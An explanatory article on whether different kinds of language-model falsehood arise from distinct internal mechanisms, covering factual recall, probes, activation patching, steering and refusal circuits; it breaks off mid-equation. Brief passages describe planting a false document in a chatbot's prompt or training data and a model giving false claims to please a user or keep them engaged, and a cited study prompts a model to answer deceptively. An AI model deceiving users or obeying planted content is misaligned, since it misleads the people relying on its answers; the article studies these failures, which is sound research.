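# Do different kinds of AI falsehood have different internal mechanisms?

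## Four kinds of false answer and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and it can then answer factual questions without looking anything up. Researchers usually call its false answers "hallucinations", but these errors can have different causes. The model may have made the answer up, the world may have changed since training, the training texts may have disagreed, or somebody may have caused the error deliberately. A person who checks the answer can sometimes tell which of these happened, but that doesn't show whether the network computes anything differently in each case.

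### One example of each

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) put questions about office-holders to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta whose training data ends in September 2022. When they asked who coaches the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the model answered Bilić. The coach was Jelavić, and Bilić matches nobody on their list of past and present coaches. This is *confabulation*, a false answer that the model makes up and that was never true of the subject.

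When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the same model answered Tom Wolf. Wolf was governor when the training data ended, but Josh Shapiro took over in January 2023. This is *stale knowledge*, an answer that was once true but has become false.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space among the typical factual errors of language models. The legend and corrections of it both circulate widely, so a model's training data very probably contains both. This is an example of *contradictory training data*, which means training texts that make incompatible claims about the same fact. A model that repeats the legend has not made it up, and the legend was never true.

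The last kind is the *adversarially induced falsehood*, a false answer that someone deliberately brings about. Suppose, to adapt an example from *HalluLens* (2025), by Bang, Ji and colleagues, that a prankster slips a document into a chatbot's prompt (the text the model receives before it answers). The document places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town, and when a user asks where those Games took place, the chatbot answers Cape Town. Someone can also induce the falsehood through the training data, by adding documents that repeat the false claim.

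The four labels can overlap, because "confabulation" and "stale knowledge" describe how an answer relates to the history of the fact, while the other two describe where the answer came from. For example, a model with a 2024 cutoff was trained on many texts that name Wolf as governor and many that name Shapiro. If it answers Wolf, the error is both stale and a product of conflicting texts. Likewise, an attacker can plant a claim that used to be true.

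To tell the kinds apart, a user needs information that the answer itself does not carry. Separating a made-up coach from an outdated one takes the full history of the post, not just the name of today's holder. Elbadry and colleagues assembled such histories from Wikidata, a public database, for 1,342 facts, and matched each answer against the dated list. The user also needs the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. In one of their cases the model named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp. That looks stale, but the cutoff was two years later, so no change after training can explain it. (They call this an anachronism and keep it apart from stale recall.)

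To trace a false answer to contradictory training data, a user would have to see the training texts, which most developers do not publish. To identify an adversarially induced falsehood, the user would need to know who wrote the material in the prompt or the training data, and why. Intent can't always be inferred from the text, because an honest mistake and a malicious one can be identical. Cossio's category of adversarial attacks also includes false details that users insert by accident.

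A language model can produce the same false sentence for different reasons. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the information and complete the sentence plausibly. It may have information about mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing an objective that the false claim serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

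### How existing taxonomies sort these cases

Researchers have mostly sorted hallucinations by one of two distinctions. The first, *intrinsic* versus *extrinsic*, depends on what the output fails to match. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when it is inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it. In their extrinsic example, a user asks a model to describe Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model praises the shop's collection of novels. In their intrinsic example, the input contains a document which says that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where the document says they took place, and the model answers Paris. That answer is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

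Recent surveys more commonly distinguish *factuality* from *faithfulness*. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) say that a factuality hallucination departs from real-world facts, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the answer's own logic. They divide factuality hallucinations into contradictions, such as the claim that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia, and fabrications, such as the claim that Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022. They trace contradictions partly to conflicting training data.

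Stale answers fit this scheme badly. Elbadry and colleagues complain that existing taxonomies classify both the invented coach and the outdated one as "factual fabrication". The taxonomy in *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, instead puts confusion between time periods under fact contradiction. Cossio has a separate category for time-related errors, "temporal disorientation", but illustrates it with the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Murakami has never won it, so by the definitions above the claim is a confabulation rather than a stale answer.

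Bang and colleagues reject this whole arrangement. They classify an answer that agrees with the training data, and is wrong only because the facts have since changed, as a factuality failure and not a hallucination. Their example is a model with a September 2023 cutoff that gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. They treat a disputed claim the same way if some part of the training data supports it, so the Great Wall answer would not be a hallucination either. A model that repeats "Cape Town" from a planted document has also not hallucinated under their definitions, because its answer agrees with its input. Only confabulation is clearly a hallucination under these definitions, whereas all four kinds would count as errors in a factuality survey.

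The stricter scheme is more useful here because it classifies answers by what they are based on as well as by whether they are true. But it still does so by comparing texts with other texts, so we have to examine the model's computation to find out whether it differs between kinds of false answer.

### What a transformer does with a question

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. One older model splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026). *MicroLens*, the source of those figures, suggests picturing the whole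 computation as a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer.

The vector running up a column is the *residual stream*. Each layer reads it and adds something to it, and nothing else links one layer to the next. In symbols, the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m$ that of its MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"). *Attention heads* move information between columns: a head at one token looks back over the earlier tokens, weights them, and copies over a transformed version of what it finds there. *MLP layers* work within a single column. At the top of the last column the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of the likely tokens becomes the next piece of the answer.

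*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares each direction in the vector space to a slider that records how strongly some property is present. For the text "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head carries the "Michael" property over to the "Jordan" token. An MLP layer combines the two into a "Michael Jordan" property, which raises other sliders, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". The facts are stored in the MLP's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. Beckmann stresses that these links are whatever training happened to produce and can be wrong. The example is idealized, and real networks spread their properties over many neurons.

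### The three-step account of factual recall

The standard description of how a transformer retrieves a fact comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). Geva and colleagues studied two models that were already small for the time, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 incomplete sentences for each. In a typical sentence, "Beats Music is owned by", "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" is the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute the model should supply.

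The model starts producing an answer at the last token of the subject's name, where the early MLP layers add information associated with the subject to the residual stream. To measure this, Geva and colleagues took the 50 words that scored highest for the vector at each layer and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, the share was close to half. When they switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%, while switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%.

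Next, information about the relation travels to the last token of the sentence, where the model will make its prediction. The attention heads at that token then extract the right attribute from the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues established this order with *attention knockout*. They set the attention weights between chosen tokens to zero over a band of neighbouring layers and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Blocking attention from the last token to the relation cut the probability by 35 to 45%, and the largest drop came from blocking earlier layers. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject cut it by up to 60%, and the largest drop came from blocking later layers.

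The final step selects the correct attribute from many candidates. Before this step, the attribute ranks about 1,000th on average among the words readable from the subject's vector, but it then ranks first in what the attention heads write to the last token. Geva and colleagues saw this selection in at least one attention layer for 68% of GPT-2's sentences, compared with 31% for the MLP layers.

Later papers often describe this process slightly differently. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Barack Obama was born in the city of". In its account, early layers enrich the representation of "Barack Obama", attention in the middle layers carries the result to the last token, and the upper layers extract "Honolulu" from it. Information follows the same route in Geva and colleagues' account, but there the attention heads extract and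 transfer the answer in one step.

Later evidence supports the outline better than the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of measurement across 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They found the expected early MLP pattern in the GPT and Llama families, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than MLP layers.

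Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject for the model to give the right answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed some layers the activations for Bill Gates instead and checked whether the model still answered "German". Across 2,000 such sentences per model, the smallest set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and the layers were often not consecutive. For roughly four facts in five, they also found a second set of different, mostly deeper layers that worked as well. They leave open whether the models ever use this second set when their activations aren't altered.

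Geva and colleagues kept only the sentences that the models completed correctly, as did Choe's and Hochman's teams. The three-step account therefore describes how a transformer produces a true answer, and it's still unclear whether false answers are produced the same way.

### The tools

Attention knockout also helps classify false answers. Cheang and colleagues block attention from the subject and measure how much the model's output changes. They use this to separate *associated* hallucinations, which depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject, from *unassociated* ones, which depend on it little.

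The simplest way to read a residual stream is the *logit lens*. It takes a vector from an intermediate layer and converts it into word probabilities, a step the model normally performs only after the final layer. Geva and colleagues did this at layer 40 of GPT-2 for the subject "Iron Man" and found "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark" among the top words.

Many properties do not correspond to a single word. To detect these, researchers train a *probe*, a small, usually linear classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. For example, to detect whether a fact has changed since the model was trained, a researcher collects activation vectors $h$ from questions about changed and unchanged facts and labels them. An algorithm then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the changed facts. The researcher tests the probe on facts that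 were not used to fit it. A probe can pass this test even if the model does not use the property.

Researchers usually grade probes and other detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a probe for changed facts gives two changed facts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two unchanged facts scores of 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a changed and an unchanged fact, the probe ranks three correctly and misranks one (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its scores are meaningless as probabilities.

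Researchers use other tools to change the computation and observe the effect. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a prompt that asks for the capital of Russia, and replaced the vector at the "Russia" token with the one from an otherwise identical prompt about Japan. Swapping the vector at layers up to 21 made the model answer Tokyo, but from layer 22 on it still answered Moscow, because the vectors at later tokens already contained the information needed for that answer.

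In *steering*, researchers add a direction to a model's activations, or remove one, to see how its behaviour changes. Zahedi and colleagues used prompts that call for one country's capital and, at the last token, added the direction that represents another capital. From layer 7 upward, this made the model name the wrong capital in at least 90% of 79 trials. Researchers can also get a direction by subtracting the activations for one kind of prompt from those for another, which is how they steer toward properties that no single word expresses.

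Researchers can use these tools to test the title question directly on a network, and there are three possible answers. Each kind of false answer may have its own mechanism, so that the computation behind an invented coach differs from the one behind an outdated governor, and an experimenter could disrupt one without affecting the other. All four kinds may instead come from one shared failure. The network would then do the same thing every time, and the differences a user sees would come from the training data, the prompt and changes in the world. Or the network may have distinct mechanisms that don't match the user's categories, with some confabulations produced in much the same way as stale answers and others produced quite differently.

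## What would make two mechanisms distinct

Each of these answers counts mechanisms, and the count depends on what we want to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers widely agree that identifying a mechanism requires saying what it does. If we want to explain how a transformer chooses its next token, one mechanism produces every answer, true or false. If we want to explain why Llama-2 names Tom Wolf in particular, nearly every fact may have its own mechanism, because different facts depend on different weights. Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention always partly determines whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins.

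The question still has a factual answer once researchers decide which differences matter. For false answers, a sensible criterion is that two kinds of error have distinct mechanisms if an experimenter can change how often the model makes either one without changing how often it makes the other. Many experiments provide only weaker evidence, such as that a probe can separate the two kinds, that their directions in activation space differ, or that different parts of the network produce them.

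### Separating two kinds with a probe

Suppose a researcher collects activations from invented answers and from outdated ones, and a probe trained on some of them sorts the rest correctly. The two sets must then differ somehow. But they probably also differ in ways unrelated to the kind of error, and the probe may be detecting one of those differences instead.

In a made-up example, a model answers 100 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. It gets 45 of the 50 obscure questions wrong, but only 5 of the 50 famous ones. A researcher trains a probe to detect false answers, but it learns only to detect obscure subjects, scoring every obscure subject 1 and every famous one 0. If we draw one false and one true answer at random, there is an 81% chance that the false one is about an obscure subject and the true one about a famous subject, so the probe ranks them correctly.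 There is an 18% chance of a tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, which makes the probe look good at detecting false answers. Within either group alone, the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score.

The same probe could make two kinds of error look distinct even if the model produced both in the same way. If nine in ten outdated answers concern famous subjects, such as the governor of Pennsylvania, and nine in ten invented answers concern obscure ones, such as the coach of NK Lokomotiva, then rarity again separates the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.90.

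Real data show a similar pattern. Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B questions about subjects and sorted the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 94% of the answers were unassociated hallucinations, 1% were associated hallucinations, and 5% were correct. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 34%, 14%, and 52%. A probe that detected only rarity would catch many of the unassociated hallucinations and miss most of the associated ones.

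Some models do contain such a signal. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes to tell real Polish people and cities from invented ones before the model began its answer. In Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, the probe's score rose with a subject's page views (a rank correlation of 0.57). The share of correct answers also rose, from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of subjects to 68% for the most-viewed tenth. The score still helped to predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and type of subject, so popularity alone doesn't explain the link.

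*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that this problem is normal, because it's hard to train a classifier that ignores every feature correlated with its label. In the extreme case, two labels agree on every training example, so the training data can't show which one the probe detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing*. The remedy is to include cases where the labels disagree, which here are false answers about famous subjects and true answers about obscure ones. Jayabahu also warns against training a new probe for each condition and comparing the scores, since a difference may come from the probes rather than the model.

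*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, sorts claims that a model "represents" a property by strength. A property is *weakly decodable* if a probe finds it in new examples that resemble the probe's training examples. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without retraining, still works after researchers alter the inputs that the property depends on. The rarity probe meets the weak standard for falsehood but would fail the strong one if tested on outdated answers about governors. Even strong decodability doesn't show that the model uses the information.

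### Comparing directions

Each linear probe has a weight vector, so researchers can ask whether the probes for two properties point the same way. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\|w_A\|\,\|w_B\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A low value can be very misleading as evidence that two probes detect different things.

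Suppose activations consist of only two numbers, which are uncorrelated. The first varies a lot between answers (a standard deviation of 10), and the second hardly varies (0.1). Probe A has weights (1, 5) and probe B has weights (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −24/26, or −0.92, so they point in almost opposite directions. But they differ only in their weight on the second number, so their scores have a correlation of 0.995 and the probes are, for practical purposes, the same detector.

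There are many directions along which a language model's activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the activations it studies, which have 8,192 numbers each, effectively vary along fewer than 100 dimensions. It also finds that the cosine predicts much better whether probes transfer when it is weighted by the variance of the data.

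Another approach is to delete what one probe reads and see whether the other property can still be found. In *null-space projection*, a researcher removes from each activation $h$ its component along the probe's weight vector $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

The original probe now gives every answer the same score. The researcher then trains a new probe for the other property on the edited activations. In the made-up example, deleting the rarity direction and retraining the falsehood probe would lower its AUROC to 0.5, revealing the mistake.

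A result where the fresh probe still works is harder to interpret, because a network can hold the same information along several directions. Ying and colleagues extracted at least five, all at right angles to each other, that each separated true from false across many subjects. Removing one of these would leave the others in place. Researchers therefore often train a probe, delete its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat. Elbadry and colleagues deleted ten directions this way and compared the damage with that from ten random deletions before concluding that their probe for outdated facts detects something other than correctness or uncertainty.

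*Concept erasure* means removing a property from activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that no linear probe can predict the property better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every class. Their method equalizes these averages with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance. The edit is usually not a right-angled projection like those above, because it takes account of how the activations vary.

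The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If true answers lay on a small circle in activation space and false answers lay on a larger circle with the same centre, their averages would match, so no linear probe could separate the true answers from the false ones. A later layer could still do so easily by measuring the distance from the centre.

Erasure can also weaken directions other than its target. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that if the directions for two properties have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, projecting one away shrinks the other to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its length. At $\rho = 0.8$, only 60% is left. So if deleting the direction for invented answers weakens the signal for outdated ones, this overlap may be the only cause.

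### Different components

Patching and attention knockout provide stronger evidence because they change the computation. If blocking attention from the subject alters one kind of false answer far more than another, the two kinds depend on different routes through the network.

Even so, different parts can do the same job. Craver (2004) uses kidneys as an example in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*. A surgeon can remove either kidney without touching the other, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. Transformers may have similar redundancy, since Hochman's team found a second set of layers that could supply most facts. Two invented answers would therefore not be different kinds of error just because one used layers 5 to 10 and the other used layers 12 to 18.

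Conversely, the same parts can be involved in different failures. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports on sets of attention heads whose removal pushes a model's language toward one of two human disorders, Broca's aphasia (halting speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). Across 13 pairs, the sets for the two disorders shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. Ties in the ranking of heads accounted for some of this overlap, but without tied heads the sets still shared 383, compared with 156 expected by chance. So finding that invented and outdated answers involve many of the same heads would not show that they have the same mechanism.

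Philosophers use a test called *mutual manipulability* to decide whether a part belongs to a mechanism. The part belongs if changing it changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. For example, an attention head belongs to the mechanism for confabulation if switching it off changes how often the model makes things up, and getting the model to make things up changes what the head does. Knockout experiments test whether the head affects the error, but probing experiments test only whether activity differs when the error occurs, so a convincing case needs both.

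### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with memory. In the 1950s, surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of a patient's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. The patient, known as H.M., could still learn new skills but could no longer retain new memories of facts and events. This pattern is a *single dissociation*. It might only mean that remembering facts is more demanding, so that any damage affects it first. A patient with the opposite pattern, who could retain facts but not learn skills, would rule out that explanation, and the two cases together would make a *double dissociation*.

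Craver describes how researchers argue that memory for facts and memory for skills are two kinds of memory. The two can fail independently, and the researchers assume that whatever can fail independently has distinct mechanisms and that a single kind of thing has only one mechanism. Craver mainly attacks the second assumption, because a mouse contains innumerable independent mechanisms and is still one kind of thing. But he thinks the assumption is reasonable for activities such as remembering, and producing a false answer is also an activity.

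For language models, the weaker premise is that independent failure implies distinct mechanisms. Craver mentions an argument by the psychologist David Plaut that researchers can disrupt two categories of memory independently even when one neural network supports both. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Plaut and Tim Shallice, in which graded damage produced crossed deficits in a network that had no separate modules. The paper's own experiments damage parts of language models, and it treats the results as a stress test of the whole model rather than as a measure of what each part normally does.

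Showing a double dissociation between confabulation and stale knowledge would take one intervention that stops the model from inventing football coaches while it still names Wolf as governor, and another that stops it from naming Wolf while it still invents coaches. The two sets of questions would have to match in how well known their subjects are and how confident the model is in its answers. Otherwise, an intervention that weakened everything would change the less confident answers first, and the result would be weak evidence about mechanisms. This is the strongest of the four tests, but given Plaut's point, it would not prove that the network contains two separate modules.

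### What produces a falsehood and what reveals it

Studies often fail to separate the cause of a false answer from the internal signal that would let an observer detect it. The same retrieval process could produce both outdated and invented answers but leave different traces in each case, for instance because the subjects differ in fame. Several different processes could also all end with the model spreading its probability thinly over many possible answers, in which case one detector would catch them all. The number of detectors needed is therefore not evidence of how many causes there are.

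In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a truth probe relies on overlap with those that affect the model's answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false, and used a *sparse autoencoder* to break its activations into thousands of simpler features. They ranked these features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

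Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted strongly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The flips did not make the model more honest. In one run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and 4 changed the other way, regardless of whether the statements were true.

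*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar mismatch outside truth probes, in vision models that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects affected the model's count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the activations at the objects, but those activations no longer affected the output.

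The same signal can both show whether a model recognizes a subject and control whether it answers. When Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B one way along a direction for familiarity, the share of questions it refused about well-known subjects rose from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way lowered refusals about unknown subjects from 73% to zero. It doesn't follow that the direction also controls which false name the model gives once it starts to answer.

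### Why the user's categories cannot be purely internal

All of these tests start from examples that somebody has labelled stale, confabulated and so on. There is a simple argument that no internal mechanism could match those labels exactly. Suppose that a developer finished a model with a September 2022 cutoff by December 2022, and that someone asked it that month, and again in February 2023, who the governor of Pennsylvania was.

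1. An answer is stale only if it was once true and has since become false.
2. Wolf was governor in December 2022 but not in February 2023, so the answer "Tom Wolf" was true on the earlier date and stale on the later one.
3. The weights and the prompt were the same on both dates. If the model always outputs its most probable token, every activation was the same too.
4. If a category is purely internal, identical computations always belong to the same category.
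5. Staleness is therefore not purely internal.

The third premise may not hold for the many chatbots that receive today's date in the prompt, because their activations would differ between December and February. But the argument also works with a single date. If Wolf had stayed in office, a model asked in February 2023 would have run the same computation, and its answer would have been true.

Elbadry and colleagues formally define a fact as changed if the correct answer at the model's cutoff differs from the correct answer in a copy of Wikidata from 27 April 2026. Using a copy from a year later would change some labels but none of the activations. Whether an answer counts as confabulation also depends on the world. If Bilić had once coached NK Lokomotiva, the same computation that produced his name would have counted as recalling a past coach.

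The argument also applies to an adversary's motive. If a prankster and a sincere user paste the same Cape Town document, the model does the same thing, but only the prankster has induced a falsehood deliberately. The same is true whether someone plants a false document in the training data deliberately or includes it by mistake, if the training runs are otherwise identical.

The argument is weaker for contradictory training data, because training on different texts almost always produces different weights, so the third premise usually fails. Whether the texts disagreed is a fact about the past, though, and in principle two different sets of texts could lead to identical weights. One model might give the Great Wall legend a probability of 70% because seven texts in ten repeated it. Another might never have read about the wall and reach 70% by analogy with other famous monuments. Conflicting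 texts could well leave a trace that researchers can find, but that trace wouldn't amount to an error, since a model that has learned both the legend and the correction may give the correct answer.

Craver distinguishes the parts inside a system that make up a phenomenon from the system's relations to its surroundings and from the history that led up to the phenomenon. Staleness depends on the model's surroundings, while conflict in the data and an adversary's motive belong to its history, so none of the three is a fact about the parts alone.

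A category that depends on outside facts can still correlate with something inside the model. Adversaries may write in ways that honest users rarely do. Conflicting texts may leave two candidate answers with similar probabilities. Training data also contain evidence of how quickly different kinds of fact change. They name many successive governors of Pennsylvania but only one state capital, so a model could learn that governors are replaced every few years, and a probe could detect this. Such a probe might work well on a test set, but it would measure how likely this kind of answer is to go out of date, so it would give "Tom Wolf" the same score in December 2022 and in February 2023.

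## Confabulation: invented answers and wrong associations

The best-known technical definition of confabulation comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It covers only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. This definition is narrower than "made up and never true" because it excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for instance after training on data that contained a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues think these consistent errors have a different mechanism, and that it's unhelpful to call everything a hallucination.

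### Measuring arbitrariness

Their detector, *semantic entropy*, has the model answer the same question several times, usually ten. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If all ten answers name G12C, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. If five name G12C and five name G12D, it is 0.69. If all ten answers have different meanings, it is 2.30.

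Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over the exact wording and 0.687 for a probe on the model's final activations. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary answers are a large share of all errors, because semantic entropy outperformed the probe even though only the probe can detect consistent errors. That's plausible, but a better probe might have outperformed semantic entropy.

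Semantic entropy measures outputs, so it can't show what the network did to produce them. It also splits the category the previous sections called confabulation. If Llama-2 named Bilić as the coach of NK Lokomotiva ten times out of ten, the answer would still be an invention, but its semantic entropy would be zero.

### Why the model answers at all

Developers train chat models to admit ignorance, so when a chatbot invents an answer, researchers need to explain both why it didn't decline to answer and where the content came from. They know more about refusal than about the source of invented content.

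Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on only one of these groups. Some features in the middle layers distinguished known from unknown subjects across all four types. One feature responds to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the nonexistent "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

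These features affect whether the chat version of the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-subject feature in the 2B model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and they could make it decline a question about a famous player. Refusals fell sharply when they edited the weights so that no layer could write along that feature's direction. Strengthening the known-subject feature had a smaller effect on refusals overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

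Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a more detailed version of this circuit in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by mapping which features raise or lower which others on a given prompt. Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball." The sentence had to continue with a sport, and the model had no information about which one. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person.

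The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which chat formatting switches on by default. Unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known subjects and known answers suppress them. For Michael Jordan, the suppression succeeds and the model outputs "basketball". To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model produced a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

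This circuit can misfire when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several known-answer and known-subject features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-answer and known-subject features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

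This explanation may be incomplete. The study in the Transformer Circuits Thread needed interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. Its account of the misfire is also based on a single case.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, had more trouble controlling refusals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. From layer 5 onward, their probe perfectly separated questions about fake subjects, such as the capital of Norlandia, from questions about real ones. But when they steered along the difference between the two groups' average activations, the model invented more answers. Amplifying a feature for unrecognized names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals. The results may differ because that feature was in layer 22, while the features that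 Ferrando and colleagues found most useful first appear around layer 9. Galeone and colleagues did better with a direction they had rotated 15 degrees toward one for typical refusal words. The model then declined 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones, and wrongly declined 1.8% of questions about real subjects.

So a model can register that a name is unfamiliar and still make up an answer. Brzezinka found a clear case of this in Qwen3-14B, whose activations separated real Polish subjects from invented ones. Yet the model never declined to answer, and it confidently invented answers about obscure subjects. Even for the most-viewed tenth of subjects, only 16% of its answers were correct.

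A misfiring refusal circuit therefore explains why a chatbot failed to decline, but a model can invent an answer without such a misfire. Claude completed the Batkin sentence with "pickleball" without the chat formatting, and models never trained to refuse invent answers all the time. Those models are the simplest to study for where the invented content comes from.

### Invented answers that depend on the subject

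A model can also recognize the subject and still answer falsely. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka measured how widely activity spreads across a model's neurons. This showed whether the model had come across a name, such as the invented "Roman Lewandowicz", but not whether it was about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

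Cheang and colleagues built their study around this difference. Suppose a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. His name and the city's appear together in many texts, and the model may have produced this false answer by the same process that produces true answers about him. This would be an associated hallucination. If the model says that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has probably learned nothing about her that could have led to that answer, so this would be an unassociated hallucination. Both answers are confabulations because neither was ever true.

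The experiment used 12,293 queries from Wikidata asking for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth; the cities are only an illustration. Cheang and colleagues gave the queries to the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, always took the most probable answer, and checked it against Wikidata. Another language model judged the unclear cases.

To sort the false answers, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token before blocking attention from the subject ($P$) and after it ($Q$), using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

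$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

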